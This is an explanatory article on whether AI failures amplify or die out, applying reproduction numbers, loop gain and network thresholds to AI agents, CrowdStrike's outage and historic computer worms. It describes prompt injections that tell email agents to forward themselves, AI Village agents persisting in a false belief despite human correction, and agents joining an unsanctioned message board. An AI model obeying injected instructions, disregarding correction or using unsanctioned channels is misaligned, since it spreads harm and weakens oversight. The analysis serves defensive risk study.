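# How to tell self-amplifying AI failures from self-limiting ones

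## What makes an AI failure self-amplifying

AI failures differ in what happens after the first error. For example, a chatbot might tell a customer that a pharmacy closes at nine when it closes at six. Once the customer ends the chat, the error goes no further, because no other conversation contains it.

A software company sends a faulty update to all its customers. Within an hour or two, the same file has crashed millions of machines.

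An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, sorts an office worker's email. One message contains an instruction for any agent that reads it to forward the message to the whole address book. The agent complies, and some of the agents that handle the recipients' email forward the message again. The number of affected agents can keep rising even though no person has made a new mistake or sent anything new.

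A failure is *self-amplifying* if each case causes, on average, more than one further case, or if its error grows with each pass round a loop. It is *self-limiting* if that average is below one or the error shrinks. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. In a *common-cause* failure, such as the faulty update, one shared fault makes many systems fail at once, with no spread between them. A case not caused by another case is a *seed*. The forwarded email may have one seed and ten thousand later cases, whereas every case in a common-cause failure is a seed.

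A failure can amplify even when most cases cause no others, because amplification depends on the average number of further cases per case. If nine in ten forwarded emails go nowhere but the tenth reaches thirty agents that comply, the average is three. The average has to be measured early, while most systems within reach are still unaffected. Over the whole life of an outbreak in a finite population, it always comes out below one, because the total includes the initial cases, which no other case caused.

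### A very large failure that did not spread

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells Falcon, a program that watches business computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent a new configuration file to Falcon on Windows machines, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was widespread despite that small share, because the firms that use CrowdStrike run many critical services.

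The fault was small. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new file required a comparison against a 21st input, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of the data in memory, and Windows crashed. The mismatch dated from a Falcon release in February. Nobody noticed it because the tests and the first files of this type had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to read that input. The tool that checked new files before release was also written for 21 inputs, so it passed this one.

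No machine brought down another. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that machines were unharmed if they came online after the file was withdrawn or had not connected during the 78 minutes it was available. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, would have kept reaching them. A practical test is whether disconnecting a failed machine protects others. Here it did not, but withdrawing the file immediately protected every machine that had not yet fetched it. The flight cancellations that day were consequences of the failure, but they did not crash more computers, so they do not count as further cases.

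Engineers have long known about this class of failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of common-cause failures in American nuclear plants. It covers two or more components that have failed, as well as components with a deficiency that would make them fail when needed. By that standard, Falcon's mismatch was already a shared defect in February, months before the first crash.

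Identical errors in a group of AI agents are weak evidence that the error spread between them, because the agents may all have been wrong from the start. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, points out that an organisation can start many instances of an agent from one specification, and that one flaw then appears identically in all of them. Using models from different developers does not fully solve this. The analysis cites an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

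### Where an error sits

Whether an AI error outlasts the run that produced it depends on where the error is stored. A *language model* is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. Its *weights* are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can then use and modify the model without restriction.

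A model's *context* is the text it works from at a given moment, including the question, the operator's instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. Context is lost when the session ends, unless software saves part of it to a file or memory that a later session reads. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. It changes the weights, so its effects are present in every later session and in every copy of the new weights. The chatbot's mistake about the pharmacy was only in one context, so closing the window ended it. If the false closing time had been in the weights, the chatbot might have repeated it to the next customer, and the result would have been a common-cause failure.

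An *agent* is a model plus software that lets it plan a step, act, observe the result and repeat. It can create files, take actions on the web or delegate work to other agents, and each of these can spread an error beyond the context where it began. Agents are also exposed to *prompt injection*, in which someone puts instructions in material a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompt injection among the typical causes of agent failure in hostile environments, along with poisoned memory, which means false or malicious entries in an agent's stored notes. The message in the office worker's mail is a prompt injection that includes a request to pass it on.

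### Four routes

A *route* is the means by which a failure spreads. The most literal route is copying programs or model weights. An agent with the necessary permissions starts a second agent with the same faulty instructions, and that one starts a third. People can also do the copying, as when a developer builds a new model on an open-weight model with a hidden defect and publishes it, and other developers build on the new model. An operator who starts ten thousand instances of a flawed agent has a common-cause failure. It becomes self-amplifying only if those instances become sources of further copies.

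Errors can also spread between agents through messages and shared files. For example, one agent might wrongly record in a project file that the client has approved the budget, and three other agents might then base their plans on it. Reid and colleagues contrast this with a single agent working alone, where the same error stays isolated. Within one session, an agent can often check its logs, but Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how repeated summaries remove everything except the conclusion, which the next agent then takes for granted.

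Errors can also pass through training data. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher has a historical date wrong, the student may learn the wrong date, and a third model trained on the student's text may learn it too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. A small amount of text can therefore transfer a good deal of skill, but this figure doesn't show whether errors transfer as easily.

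Lastly, an AI failure can amplify itself through its effects on the world. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, notes that using predictions changes later data. Suppose a lender's model overestimates a district's default rate by 10 percentage points. The lender raises interest rates there, and some borrowers who would have paid now default. The lender then trains its next model on those defaults. If the new estimate is 12 points above the original true rate, one pass round the loop has multiplied the error by 1.2, and further passes at that rate will enlarge it. If the new estimate is only 5 points above the original true rate, the factor is 0.5, and further passes at that rate will shrink the error. This factor is the *loop gain*, the counterpart of the R used for failures with separate cases.

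A single failure may spread by several routes in turn. A false claim that begins in a message between agents can end up on a public web page, and then in the training data of a model whose developers never saw the message.

### Cautions in using the classes

Self-limiting failures can still be harmful. If an agent deletes a firm's only backup, the firm has lost it even if the failure produces no further cases. The CrowdStrike outage did not spread from one computer to another, so its R was zero, but it still caused a serious loss of service. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 US hospitals and found disruptions at 759 of them. Of the 1,098 affected services they examined, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images. Technicians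 had to repair each computer by hand. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than 48. The scans show which systems stopped responding but cannot show whether any patients were harmed.

A self-limiting fault can also become self-amplifying when deployment grows. Suppose one in ten agents that receive a certain injected instruction obeys it and passes it on. If each affected agent writes to five others, it causes an average of 0.5 new cases, and the failure dies out. If each writes to twenty, it causes an average of two, and the failure grows, even though the model and the instruction are the same. The number of systems that one affected system reaches is its *fan-out*, and the chance that a system it reaches takes up the failure is the *adoption probability*. In this example, only the fan-out changes.

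Connections between AI agents are still at an early stage. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and concluded that organisations rarely connect agents deliberately, with coding tools the main exception. But agents that belong to different people already interact through documents and calendars. The network can also grow without a decision by the operator, as when a company builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends their own agent to use it. A finding that a fault is self-limiting therefore covers only the connections that existed when the fault was measured.

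Finally, a failure can persist without growing. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. One agent referred to a 93-person mailing list that did not exist, another created an empty file with the list's name, and all four spent four days searching for the contents while people repeatedly told them there was no list. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that the agents eventually gave up, while Reid and colleagues report that a person stepped in to stop them. If the agents gave up, the error ended on its own; if a person stopped them, it needed a *brake*, the general term for anything that lowers R or the loop gain. Either way, the belief could spread no further once all four agents held it. Its persistence shows that it was hard to correct, but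 we can't tell from this case what would have happened in a group of four hundred.

### What growth means for catastrophic risk

Whether a failure is self-amplifying or self-limiting determines how much time there is to prevent harm to a whole society. If the number of affected systems doubles every day, a single case becomes 1,024 after ten days. A response team that can repair a thousand systems can end the failure until about then, but afterwards it falls further behind each day. How soon that deadline arrives depends on the *generation time*, the average time from one case to the cases it causes. Generation time can be very short when a failure spreads between programs, and Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can cascade through a system of agents before a human can intervene. The CrowdStrike outage had no such deadline, because once the company had withdrawn the file, delay did not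 add to the number of machines to repair. Each hour of delay was still costly, but by July 29 about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online.

Growth also weakens the link between how a failure starts and how large it becomes. In a self-limiting failure, ten times as many seeds produce roughly ten times as many cases. The failure that doubles daily reaches any given size a little over three days sooner if it starts with ten seeds instead of one. If the growth continues until it has used up the systems within reach, the final size is nearly the same. If a brake takes hold on a fixed date instead, ten times the seeds do produce about ten times the cases, but so does applying the brake three days later. So a small first case is poor evidence of a small failure. On July 8, 2026, a single agent at OpenAI posted the first message on an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent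 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents had posted there within a few hours and about 1,200 took part that week.

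## Calculating whether a failure grows or dies out

The reproduction number, R, mainly determines whether a first case leads to five others or to a thousand. In the simplest model, R is fan-out times adoption probability. Suppose an agent adopts a harmful instruction and forwards it to two other agents an hour until its session ends two hours later. Its fan-out is 4. If each recipient has a 20% chance of adopting the instruction, R = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

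Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply this model to AI agents. They treat fan-out as the rate at which an affected agent contacts others multiplied by the time it stays affected. That time ends when the agent corrects itself, or when someone isolates or resets it. They also warn against estimating R from a test in which one agent hands a bad plan to another. Such a test gives evidence about adoption, but not about how many agents an affected one would reach in a real deployment.

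### When R is below 1

With R at 0.8, a seed causes 0.8 further cases on average, those cause 0.64, those cause 0.512, and so on. Each case the seed causes starts its own chain, which is on average as large as the seed's. So if T is the average total, counting the seed, then T = 1 + 0.8T, which gives T = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. For any R below 1, the average total is 1/(1 − R).

Individual seeds vary widely around that average. A common assumption is that the number of further cases per case follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent, unlikely events. Under that assumption, 45% of seeds cause nothing further, while about 3% lead to 30 cases or more. A cluster of 30 is therefore weak evidence that R exceeds 1.

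The average total also climbs steeply as R approaches 1, from 10 cases at R = 0.9 to 100 at R = 0.99. A self-limiting failure can therefore still produce many incidents, and when R is near 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the expected total.

### When R is above 1

Suppose the operator lets sessions run for four hours instead of two. Fan-out doubles to 8 and R to 1.6, so each generation of cases is on average 1.6 times as large as the one before. A single seed may still die out. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) points out that an R above 1 is necessary for an outbreak but does not guarantee one, because chance can end the spread while there are few cases.

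The chain from one seed dies out with probability z. This happens if the seed causes no further case, or if it causes one and that case's chain dies out, or if it causes two and both chains die out, and so on. With a Poisson distribution, the probabilities of these outcomes add up to z = e^(−R(1 − z)), where e is about 2.718. For R = 1.6, setting z = 0 on the right-hand side gives 0.20, the chance that the seed causes no further case. Putting 0.20 back in gives 0.28, then 0.32, and the values settle at 0.36. So about 36% of single seeds die out and 64% take off. With five independent seeds, the chance that at least one takes off is over 99%.

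The 64% depends on how evenly agents pass the failure on. If sessions end at random moments, after four hours on average, many agents never pass the failure on and a few pass it on many times. R is still 1.6, but only 37.5% of seeds take off. In the earlier forwarded-email example, R was 3 but nine in ten emails weren't passed on, so fewer than one seed in ten would take off. A fault of that kind can die out repeatedly in testing before it causes a large outbreak.

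Halving the affected time, to sessions of two hours, reverses the operator's change. It brings fan-out back to 4 and R back to 0.8, which cuts the chance of take-off from 64% to zero. A brake helps most when it brings R from above 1 to below 1. If R starts at 3, halving it to 1.5 lowers the share of seeds that take off only from 94% to 58%. If R starts at 0.8, halving it to 0.4 lowers the average total from 5 cases to 1.7.

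### Speed is a separate quantity

R measures growth per generation, so finding the doubling time in hours or days also requires the length of a generation. After n generations, the number of new cases has grown by a factor of Rⁿ, so it doubles in log 2 / log R generations, or about 1.5 when R = 1.6. If an agent forwards messages steadily through a four-hour session, the average generation time is about two hours, and cases double roughly every three hours. If the same instruction spread through a weekly report with the same R, doubling would take about ten days.

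In the standard model that Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe, R is the infection rate divided by the recovery rate, and the early growth rate is the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Multiplying both rates by ten does not change R, but it makes the outbreak grow ten times as fast.

| R | Average cases per seed | Chance that one seed takes off | Generations to double |
|---|---|---|---|
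| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | never |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 | never |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0 | never |
| 1.1 | limited only by saturation | 18% | 7.3 |
| 1.6 | limited only by saturation | 64% | 1.5 |
| 3 | limited only by saturation | 94% | 0.6 |

R determines how strong a brake has to be, and the doubling time determines how soon it must work. With an R of 1.6, the brake must prevent more than 37.5% of further cases for the failure to die out. With an R of 3, it must prevent more than two-thirds.

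### Saturation and the S-shaped curve

No outbreak keeps doubling indefinitely. Suppose the instruction with an R of 1.6 circulates among 1,000 agents. As more agents adopt it, more messages reach agents that already have it, so the average number of new cases each case causes falls in proportion to the share of agents still unaffected. When that share falls to 62.5%, each case causes only one more on average (1.6 × 0.625 = 1), and from then on new cases decline. A graph of the running total looks like a stretched S, erratic at first, then steep, then flat.

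Where the curve flattens depends on what happens to agents that recover. If they cannot adopt the instruction again, the outbreak ends after reaching about 64% of them. If they can, the share of affected agents may settle at a steady level. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, gives the formula for that share in an early model of computer viruses, which works out to 1 − 1/R. With an R of 1.6, that is 375 of the 1,000 agents at any time. AI agents could reach this steady level because, as Wu and colleagues note, recovery does not make them permanently immune.

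New cases can slow because a brake is working or because the failure is running out of targets. Distinguishing the two requires counting the agents that remain unaffected and within reach, as well as the cases.

### Preventing seeds and stopping spread

How often seeds appear is separate from R. If one task in a million produces a seed and a company runs 100,000 tasks a day, a seed appears about every ten days. If the company makes seeds ten times rarer and R is 0.8, the number of cases also falls tenfold. If R is 1.6, outbreaks still take off, but about every 156 days instead of about every 16.

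That helps, but it doesn't slow an outbreak that has already begun. If 1,000 agents have just adopted the instruction and most others are still unaffected, the next generation will contain about 1,600 cases whether or not another seed appears. Wu and colleagues make the same point about training agents to avoid errors on ordinary tasks, which reduces the opportunities for an outbreak but doesn't by itself lower R. To stop an outbreak, agents must have fewer contacts, adopt the instruction less often or stay affected for less time.

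### Loop gain and the $23 million book

When a failure has no separate cases to count, loop gain replaces R. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes an example. A member of Eisen's biology lab wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

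Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The loop gain is the product of the two steps:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The product exceeds 1, so both prices grew, by about 27% with each daily pass, and doubled roughly every three days. Soon after Eisen began watching, the higher price was $3,536,675.57. Applying this gain eight times gives a figure within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

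Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a markup to cover the cost of buying a copy if someone ordered one. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either rule would have changed the price once and stopped. Inspecting either rule alone would not have revealed the problem, because whether prices grew depended on the product of the two multipliers.

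The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath noticed the price at its peak. The next day profnath's copy cost $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. That is again 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running. Resetting a price does not change the loop gain, so if profnath's rule had resumed as well, 51 more daily passes would have taken the book back above $23 million. A price ceiling would have stopped the growth permanently, as would an undercut of more than 21% by profnath, which would have brought the loop gain below 1.

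Corrections can also have too much gain. If a system corrects by 1.5 times the error, an error of 10 units becomes 5 units on the opposite side, and it keeps shrinking with each pass. If the system corrects by 2.5 times the error, the 10 units become 15 on the opposite side, and the swings grow. Whether the error grows depends on the size of the factor that multiplies it on each pass, even when the error switches sides.

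### Populations with more than one kind of agent

A single R treats all agents as alike. Real deployments mix types, and an average over them can mislead. Epidemiologists use a table called a next-generation matrix, in which each entry is the average number of new cases of one type caused by one case of another. Suppose a company runs many worker agents, which carry out tasks, and a few coordinators, which assign them:

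| | Caused by one affected worker | Caused by one affected coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Further workers | 0.5 | 5 |
| Further coordinators | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The failure would die out among workers alone or coordinators alone, since each affected worker causes only 0.5 further affected workers and each affected coordinator only 0.5 further affected coordinators. But five affected workers and one affected coordinator together cause 5 × 0.5 + 1 × 5 = 7.5 affected workers and 5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 affected coordinators. Both numbers have grown by a factor of 1.5 and the ratio is still five to one, so the next generation will grow by the same factor. That factor is the R of the whole population. It is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, which is how *Complex responses to movement-based disease control*, a study of livestock disease, defines R.

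If the company has a hundred workers for every coordinator, an agent picked at random causes about 0.75 further cases on average. A tester who sampled agents at random would conclude that the failure was self-limiting, even though the number of cases grows by half in each generation. The matrix also helps identify where to intervene: cutting the number of workers that each coordinator affects from 5 to below 1.25 brings R below 1, without any change to the workers. *Projecting a second wave of COVID-19 in Japan with variable interventions* applies the same method to people, using a two-by-two matrix to divide transmission into low-risk and high-risk groups.

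R depends partly on what the modeller counts as a new case. An agent that resumes a bad plan from its own saved notes could count as a new case or as the old one continuing. *The Failure of R0* illustrates the problem by adding the same amount to both the rate of new infections and the rate of removal. With rates of 1.6 and 1, R is 1.6. Adding 5 to each rate lowers R to 6.6/6, or 1.1. Both values are above 1, so both mean growth, but 1.1 looks much closer to the threshold. Two teams should agree on what counts as a case before they compare their estimates.

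### Uneven networks

In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM modelled computer viruses on a network whose members had roughly similar numbers of links. According to a summary by Chakrabarti and colleagues, a virus dies out in this model if its spreading rate (the rate of infection along one link divided by the rate of cure) is below 1 divided by the average number of links. This is equivalent to R being below 1. Most networks are less even than the one in the model, because a few members have far more links than the rest.

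IBM's records suggest the threshold mattered in practice. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, followed several hundred thousand PCs for six years and saw fewer than 10% of known DOS viruses in real incidents. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the low share partly to many viruses falling below the threshold. Growth was also slower than exponential. In the IBM models, global spread can slow to nearly linear when people exchange software mainly within small groups.

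Well-connected members, or hubs, have the opposite effect. They are more likely than others to catch a failure, and they then pass it to more systems. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents have 4 links each and the other 10 have 100 each. The average is about 5 links, so with a spreading rate of 0.1 the simple formula gives an R of 0.5. A formula that allows for hubs replaces the average number of links with the average of the squared number of links divided by the average number of links, here 116/5, or about 23. R is then about 2.3, and the failure spreads.

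In some networks this correction has no upper limit. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied networks in which the number of links per member varies so widely that the average of its square keeps rising as the network grows. The threshold then falls towards zero, and in a large enough network a virus can persist at any spreading rate. They found no threshold in simulations on networks of up to 8.5 million members. However, a virus can persist while infecting few members. By their approximate formula, a spreading rate of 0.1 keeps about 7% of members infected, and a rate of 0.05 only about 0.25%. This matched the record of real viruses between 1996 and 2000, many of which survived at low levels for months after a remedy was available.

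The threshold vanishes only in networks that grow without limit. In *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that a finite network has a threshold, because its hubs can have only so many links. That threshold can still be very low. In one such network of about 10,000 members, it was close to a tenth of the threshold in an even network with the same average number of links. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) adds that chance eventually ends every outbreak of this kind in a finite network, even far above the threshold. However, Chakrabarti and colleagues observe that this could take as long as the age of the universe.

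The finite result is more useful for AI agents, whose networks may or may not have this shape. Limiting how many agents any single agent or shared file can reach raises the threshold, and the largest hubs are the place to start. Chakrabarti and colleagues also caution that two networks with the same spread of link numbers can behave differently. They prove that, in their model, the threshold for any network is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the table showing who connects to whom. An operator with a full map of connections can calculate this directly, but if the map leaves out a shared folder, the calculation won't describe the real network.

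### Where the model breaks

The calculations so far assume that each recipient adopts the failure independently, but copies of one model often do not. Suppose a fifth of all agents run a version that always adopts the harmful instruction, and the rest never do. The average adoption probability is 0.2, so with a fan-out of 4 the formula gives an R of 0.8. But if one firm runs only the vulnerable version and its agents write mostly to each other, R inside that firm is close to 4. An analyst who mistakes a common-cause failure for spread will instead overestimate R, calculating a huge value when the true one is zero.

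R can also change while the failure spreads. A person may reword an instruction that too many agents have refused, or an agent may paraphrase it into something more persuasive. Suppose R is 0.8, but one case in a hundred produces a variant with an R of 1.6. The average seed leads to five cases, so there are 0.05 variants per seed, and each variant has a 64% chance of starting an outbreak. About 3% of seeds would then lead to an outbreak, even though an R of 0.8 appeared to rule one out. With thousands of seeds, at least one outbreak is almost certain.

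People change R too, usually lowering it, and they change the case count at the same time. In early 1992 news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe the disks of up to millions of computers on March 6. White and colleagues estimated that it would destroy data on about as many machines as ordinary disk failures would that day. Alarmed owners bought anti-virus software and checked their computers, and virus reports reached unprecedented levels in the two weeks before March 6. Reports rose because people were finding infections that had been there for days or weeks, not because the viruses were spreading faster. People found about three times as many infections of an older virus, Stoned, as of Michelangelo. In the following months reports fell below their earlier level, partly because the search had removed so many infections. An R calculated from the reports in the two weeks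 before March 6 would have indicated explosive growth while the number of infected machines was falling.

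## What computer worms show about growth and its limits

Estimating R requires a count of early cases, which nobody makes for most failures. Computer worms are an exception because many of them look for new machines by contacting Internet addresses at random. Researchers who monitor a large block of unused addresses can therefore see infected machines all over the world as they search. In July 2001, this method gave researchers something close to a controlled experiment.

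### Code Red with and without its bug

Code Red infected web servers that ran Microsoft's IIS software. Each infected machine generated a list of random addresses and tried to break into the machine at each one. Computers calculate random numbers from a starting value, and the first version of the worm, which appeared on July 12, always used the same one, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that the infected machines all contacted the same 23 addresses in the block the researchers were monitoring.

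A new copy therefore began with machines that earlier copies had already tried to infect. Only the copies furthest down the lists could find new victims, so extra copies did little to speed up the spread. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, describes the growth as linear and notes that this version never compromised many machines.

On July 19 a second version appeared, in which each copy used a different starting value. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, peaking at over 2,000 a minute.

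The comparison is unusually clean because the two versions were otherwise almost the same. Moore and colleagues found no other difference between them. Staniford and colleagues report that the second version also stopped defacing web pages and added an attack on the White House website, but neither change affects how a copy finds its next target. Server owners also had an extra week to install Microsoft's patch before the second version arrived, which should have slowed its spread.

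The fan-out changed, while the number of attempts each copy made stayed the same. In the first version, most copies had a fan-out near zero because other copies had already reached the same targets. Likewise, a thousand copies of an AI agent that all write to the same twenty recipients can affect only those twenty, but if each copy has its own twenty contacts, the failure can reach 20,000.

### Running out of targets

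Staniford and colleagues estimated from the rate of break-in attempts at one site that each infected server initially found about 1.8 others an hour. That rate implies a doubling time of 23 minutes, although *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives 37 minutes. R was high because infected servers could keep searching for hours. At the early rate, a server would have found 18 others in ten hours.

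With an R that high, growth continues until few targets remain. The number of copies stopped rising a few hours before midnight UTC, when the worm had found most of the vulnerable servers. At midnight the worm stopped spreading until August 1, as programmed.

When the worm resumed, each copy found only about 0.7 servers an hour. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems. At that rate, a copy would still produce seven new cases in ten hours, and the worm reached about 275,000 addresses by the end of the day. Owners would have had to protect more than 94% of the servers to bring R from 18 to below 1.

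They may have patched fewer machines than that inference suggests. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected addresses each day and found that only about 32% of the machines had the patch when the worm returned, even though the news had covered both the worm and its expected return. The share rose to 64% only after the worm began spreading again. Something else probably caused part of the slowdown in August, perhaps Internet providers blocking web traffic to and from their customers.

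A worm stops growing when it runs out of targets, but the infection remains. Code Red came back every month, stronger each time. Staniford and colleagues could not explain this, but they suggest that new Windows servers, which came with IIS preinstalled, were adding targets.

Conficker lasted far longer. It appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, initially through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. A coalition of companies and researchers blocked the web addresses from which it took instructions, but that did not clean the infected machines, and many stayed infected for years. A steady count like this does not by itself show whether R is about 1, with new infections replacing those that owners clean up, or whether nobody is repairing the machines.

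### Running out of bandwidth

Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, infected computers running Microsoft's database software. CAIDA (2003), an Internet measurement group in San Diego, estimated that the number of infected computers initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. Code Red had to wait for replies from the machines it contacted, which limited each infected machine to about 11 attempts a second. Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, which early on averaged about 4,000 a second.

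After about three minutes the copies were sending more than 55 million packets a second, and parts of the network had no capacity for more. Each newly infected machine then competed with the others for bandwidth and added little to the total traffic. At the initial rate, a single copy could have spread to 90% of the 75,000 known victims in under three minutes, even allowing for the falling number of machines left to infect. The worm infected 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to Moore and colleagues, so the shortage of bandwidth delayed it by a few minutes but protected few machines. The shortage also caused most of the harm, because other services needed the same connections, and airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed.

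Slammer's random number generator was also faulty, with two programming errors that confined each copy to a limited set of addresses. But each copy took its starting value from how long its machine had been running, so different copies searched different sets and together covered most of the Internet. A similar fault had severely limited the spread of the first Code Red because all its copies searched the same addresses.

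### Destroying the host

The Witty worm spread on March 19, 2004 through a flaw in firewall programs from Internet Security Systems. Each copy sent 20,000 packets, overwrote a small, randomly chosen part of the disk, and repeated this until the machine crashed. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that the worm infected at most 12,000 machines. It peaked after about 45 minutes, and half the infected machines were inactive within 12 hours. The paper attributes the decline mainly to the crashes, although filtering and repairs also contributed.

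A worm of this kind dies out early only if its hosts fail before they have passed it on. With 12,000 targets among 4.3 billion possible addresses, each copy of Witty needed about 358,000 packets on average to find one. Sending them took 18 rounds of sending and overwriting, or about 17 minutes at the average speed. R was therefore above 1 if the typical machine survived longer than that, and the growth curve suggests most did. Witty had few machines left to infect by the time crashes became common.

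The worm was also unlikely to die out by chance, because it started from so many machines. It appeared on 110 of them in its first ten seconds, far more than one copy could have found by searching. Whoever released it had probably prepared a list of targets or already controlled some of the machines.

### Built-in stops

Code Red's schedule was visible in its code, and analysts at the security company eEye began studying the first version the day after it appeared. The scheduled stop at midnight still did not end the outbreak, because machines whose clocks were wrong kept spreading the worm and started its renewed spread in August.

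The WannaCry worm, which encrypted files and demanded payment, could be stopped in a way its makers seem not to have intended. Each copy first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it received an answer. In May 2017 a security researcher registered the address to study the worm, and found out only afterwards that this had halted it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, puts the time from launch to halt at seven hours.

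NotPetya followed in June and had no comparable switch. Russia aimed it at Ukraine, where it entered companies through an update to accounting software. Halstead and Righetti describe it as designed to confine the damage to Ukraine, yet it caused severe harm around the world. Many of the companies it entered had networks that extended far beyond Ukraine, so releasing the worm there did not contain it.

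In March, two months before WannaCry, Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw behind both worms. The patch only partly limited NotPetya's spread, because that worm also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could expose many patched ones.

### Brakes from outside

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that infected thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet. Nobody measured its growth rate, but *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) gives a timeline compiled from messages and logs. Within about six hours, the worm had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT.

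Morris had apparently foreseen that repeated infections could overload a machine, so when two copies met on one computer, one was supposed to quit. But one copy in seven never checked for others, which Spafford considers the likely main cause of the overload. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, also found timing errors that often defeated the check. At the University of Utah, the load on one computer, normally below 10 at that time of night, climbed to 100 in about an hour. The extra copies probably made the worm spread faster, but they also made it conspicuous, and administrators across the country began to fight it.

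By five the next morning, less than 12 hours after the release, a group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt the spread. The instructions were slow to reach other sites. Many administrators had shut off electronic mail because the worm was spreading through mail programs, so they could not receive the instructions by mail. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. It delayed some critical messages by as much as twenty hours, while the worm continued to enter by other routes. Because of those other routes, repairing the mail program alone was not enough, and staff at Purdue University found that the worm had reinfected repaired machines. Blocking one route does not stop the growth if the remaining routes are enough to keep R above 1.

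People responded to Slammer much faster. Within an hour many sites were blocking its packets, which were easy to recognise and filter. But an hour was more than 400 times Slammer's initial doubling time, and by then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine. The filters freed bandwidth but prevented very few infections.

The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 spread through npm, a public registry from which programmers download packages of reusable code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages. Its fan-out therefore depended on how many packages each victim maintained and how many other developers installed them. Unlike Slammer, it also had to pass through a central registry to reach each new victim, so the registry's owner, GitHub, could remove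 infected packages for everyone at once. GitHub removed more than 500, which ended the first outbreak, but another version spread in November.

### Which endings could someone have foreseen?

For most of these worms, enough information existed before release to predict what kind of ending the spread would have. The table shows this alongside the number of targets that remained when that ending began.

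| Ending | Example | What a forecaster needed to know | Targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted targets | Code Red, second version | Number of vulnerable servers | Few |
| Exhausted resource | Slammer | Sending rate and network capacity | Few within ten minutes |
| Self-destruction | Witty | How long an infected machine survives | Few |
| Built-in stop | WannaCry | The code, and whether anyone would trigger the stop | Many |
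| Outside brake | Morris | How soon people would notice and agree on a fix | Unknown |

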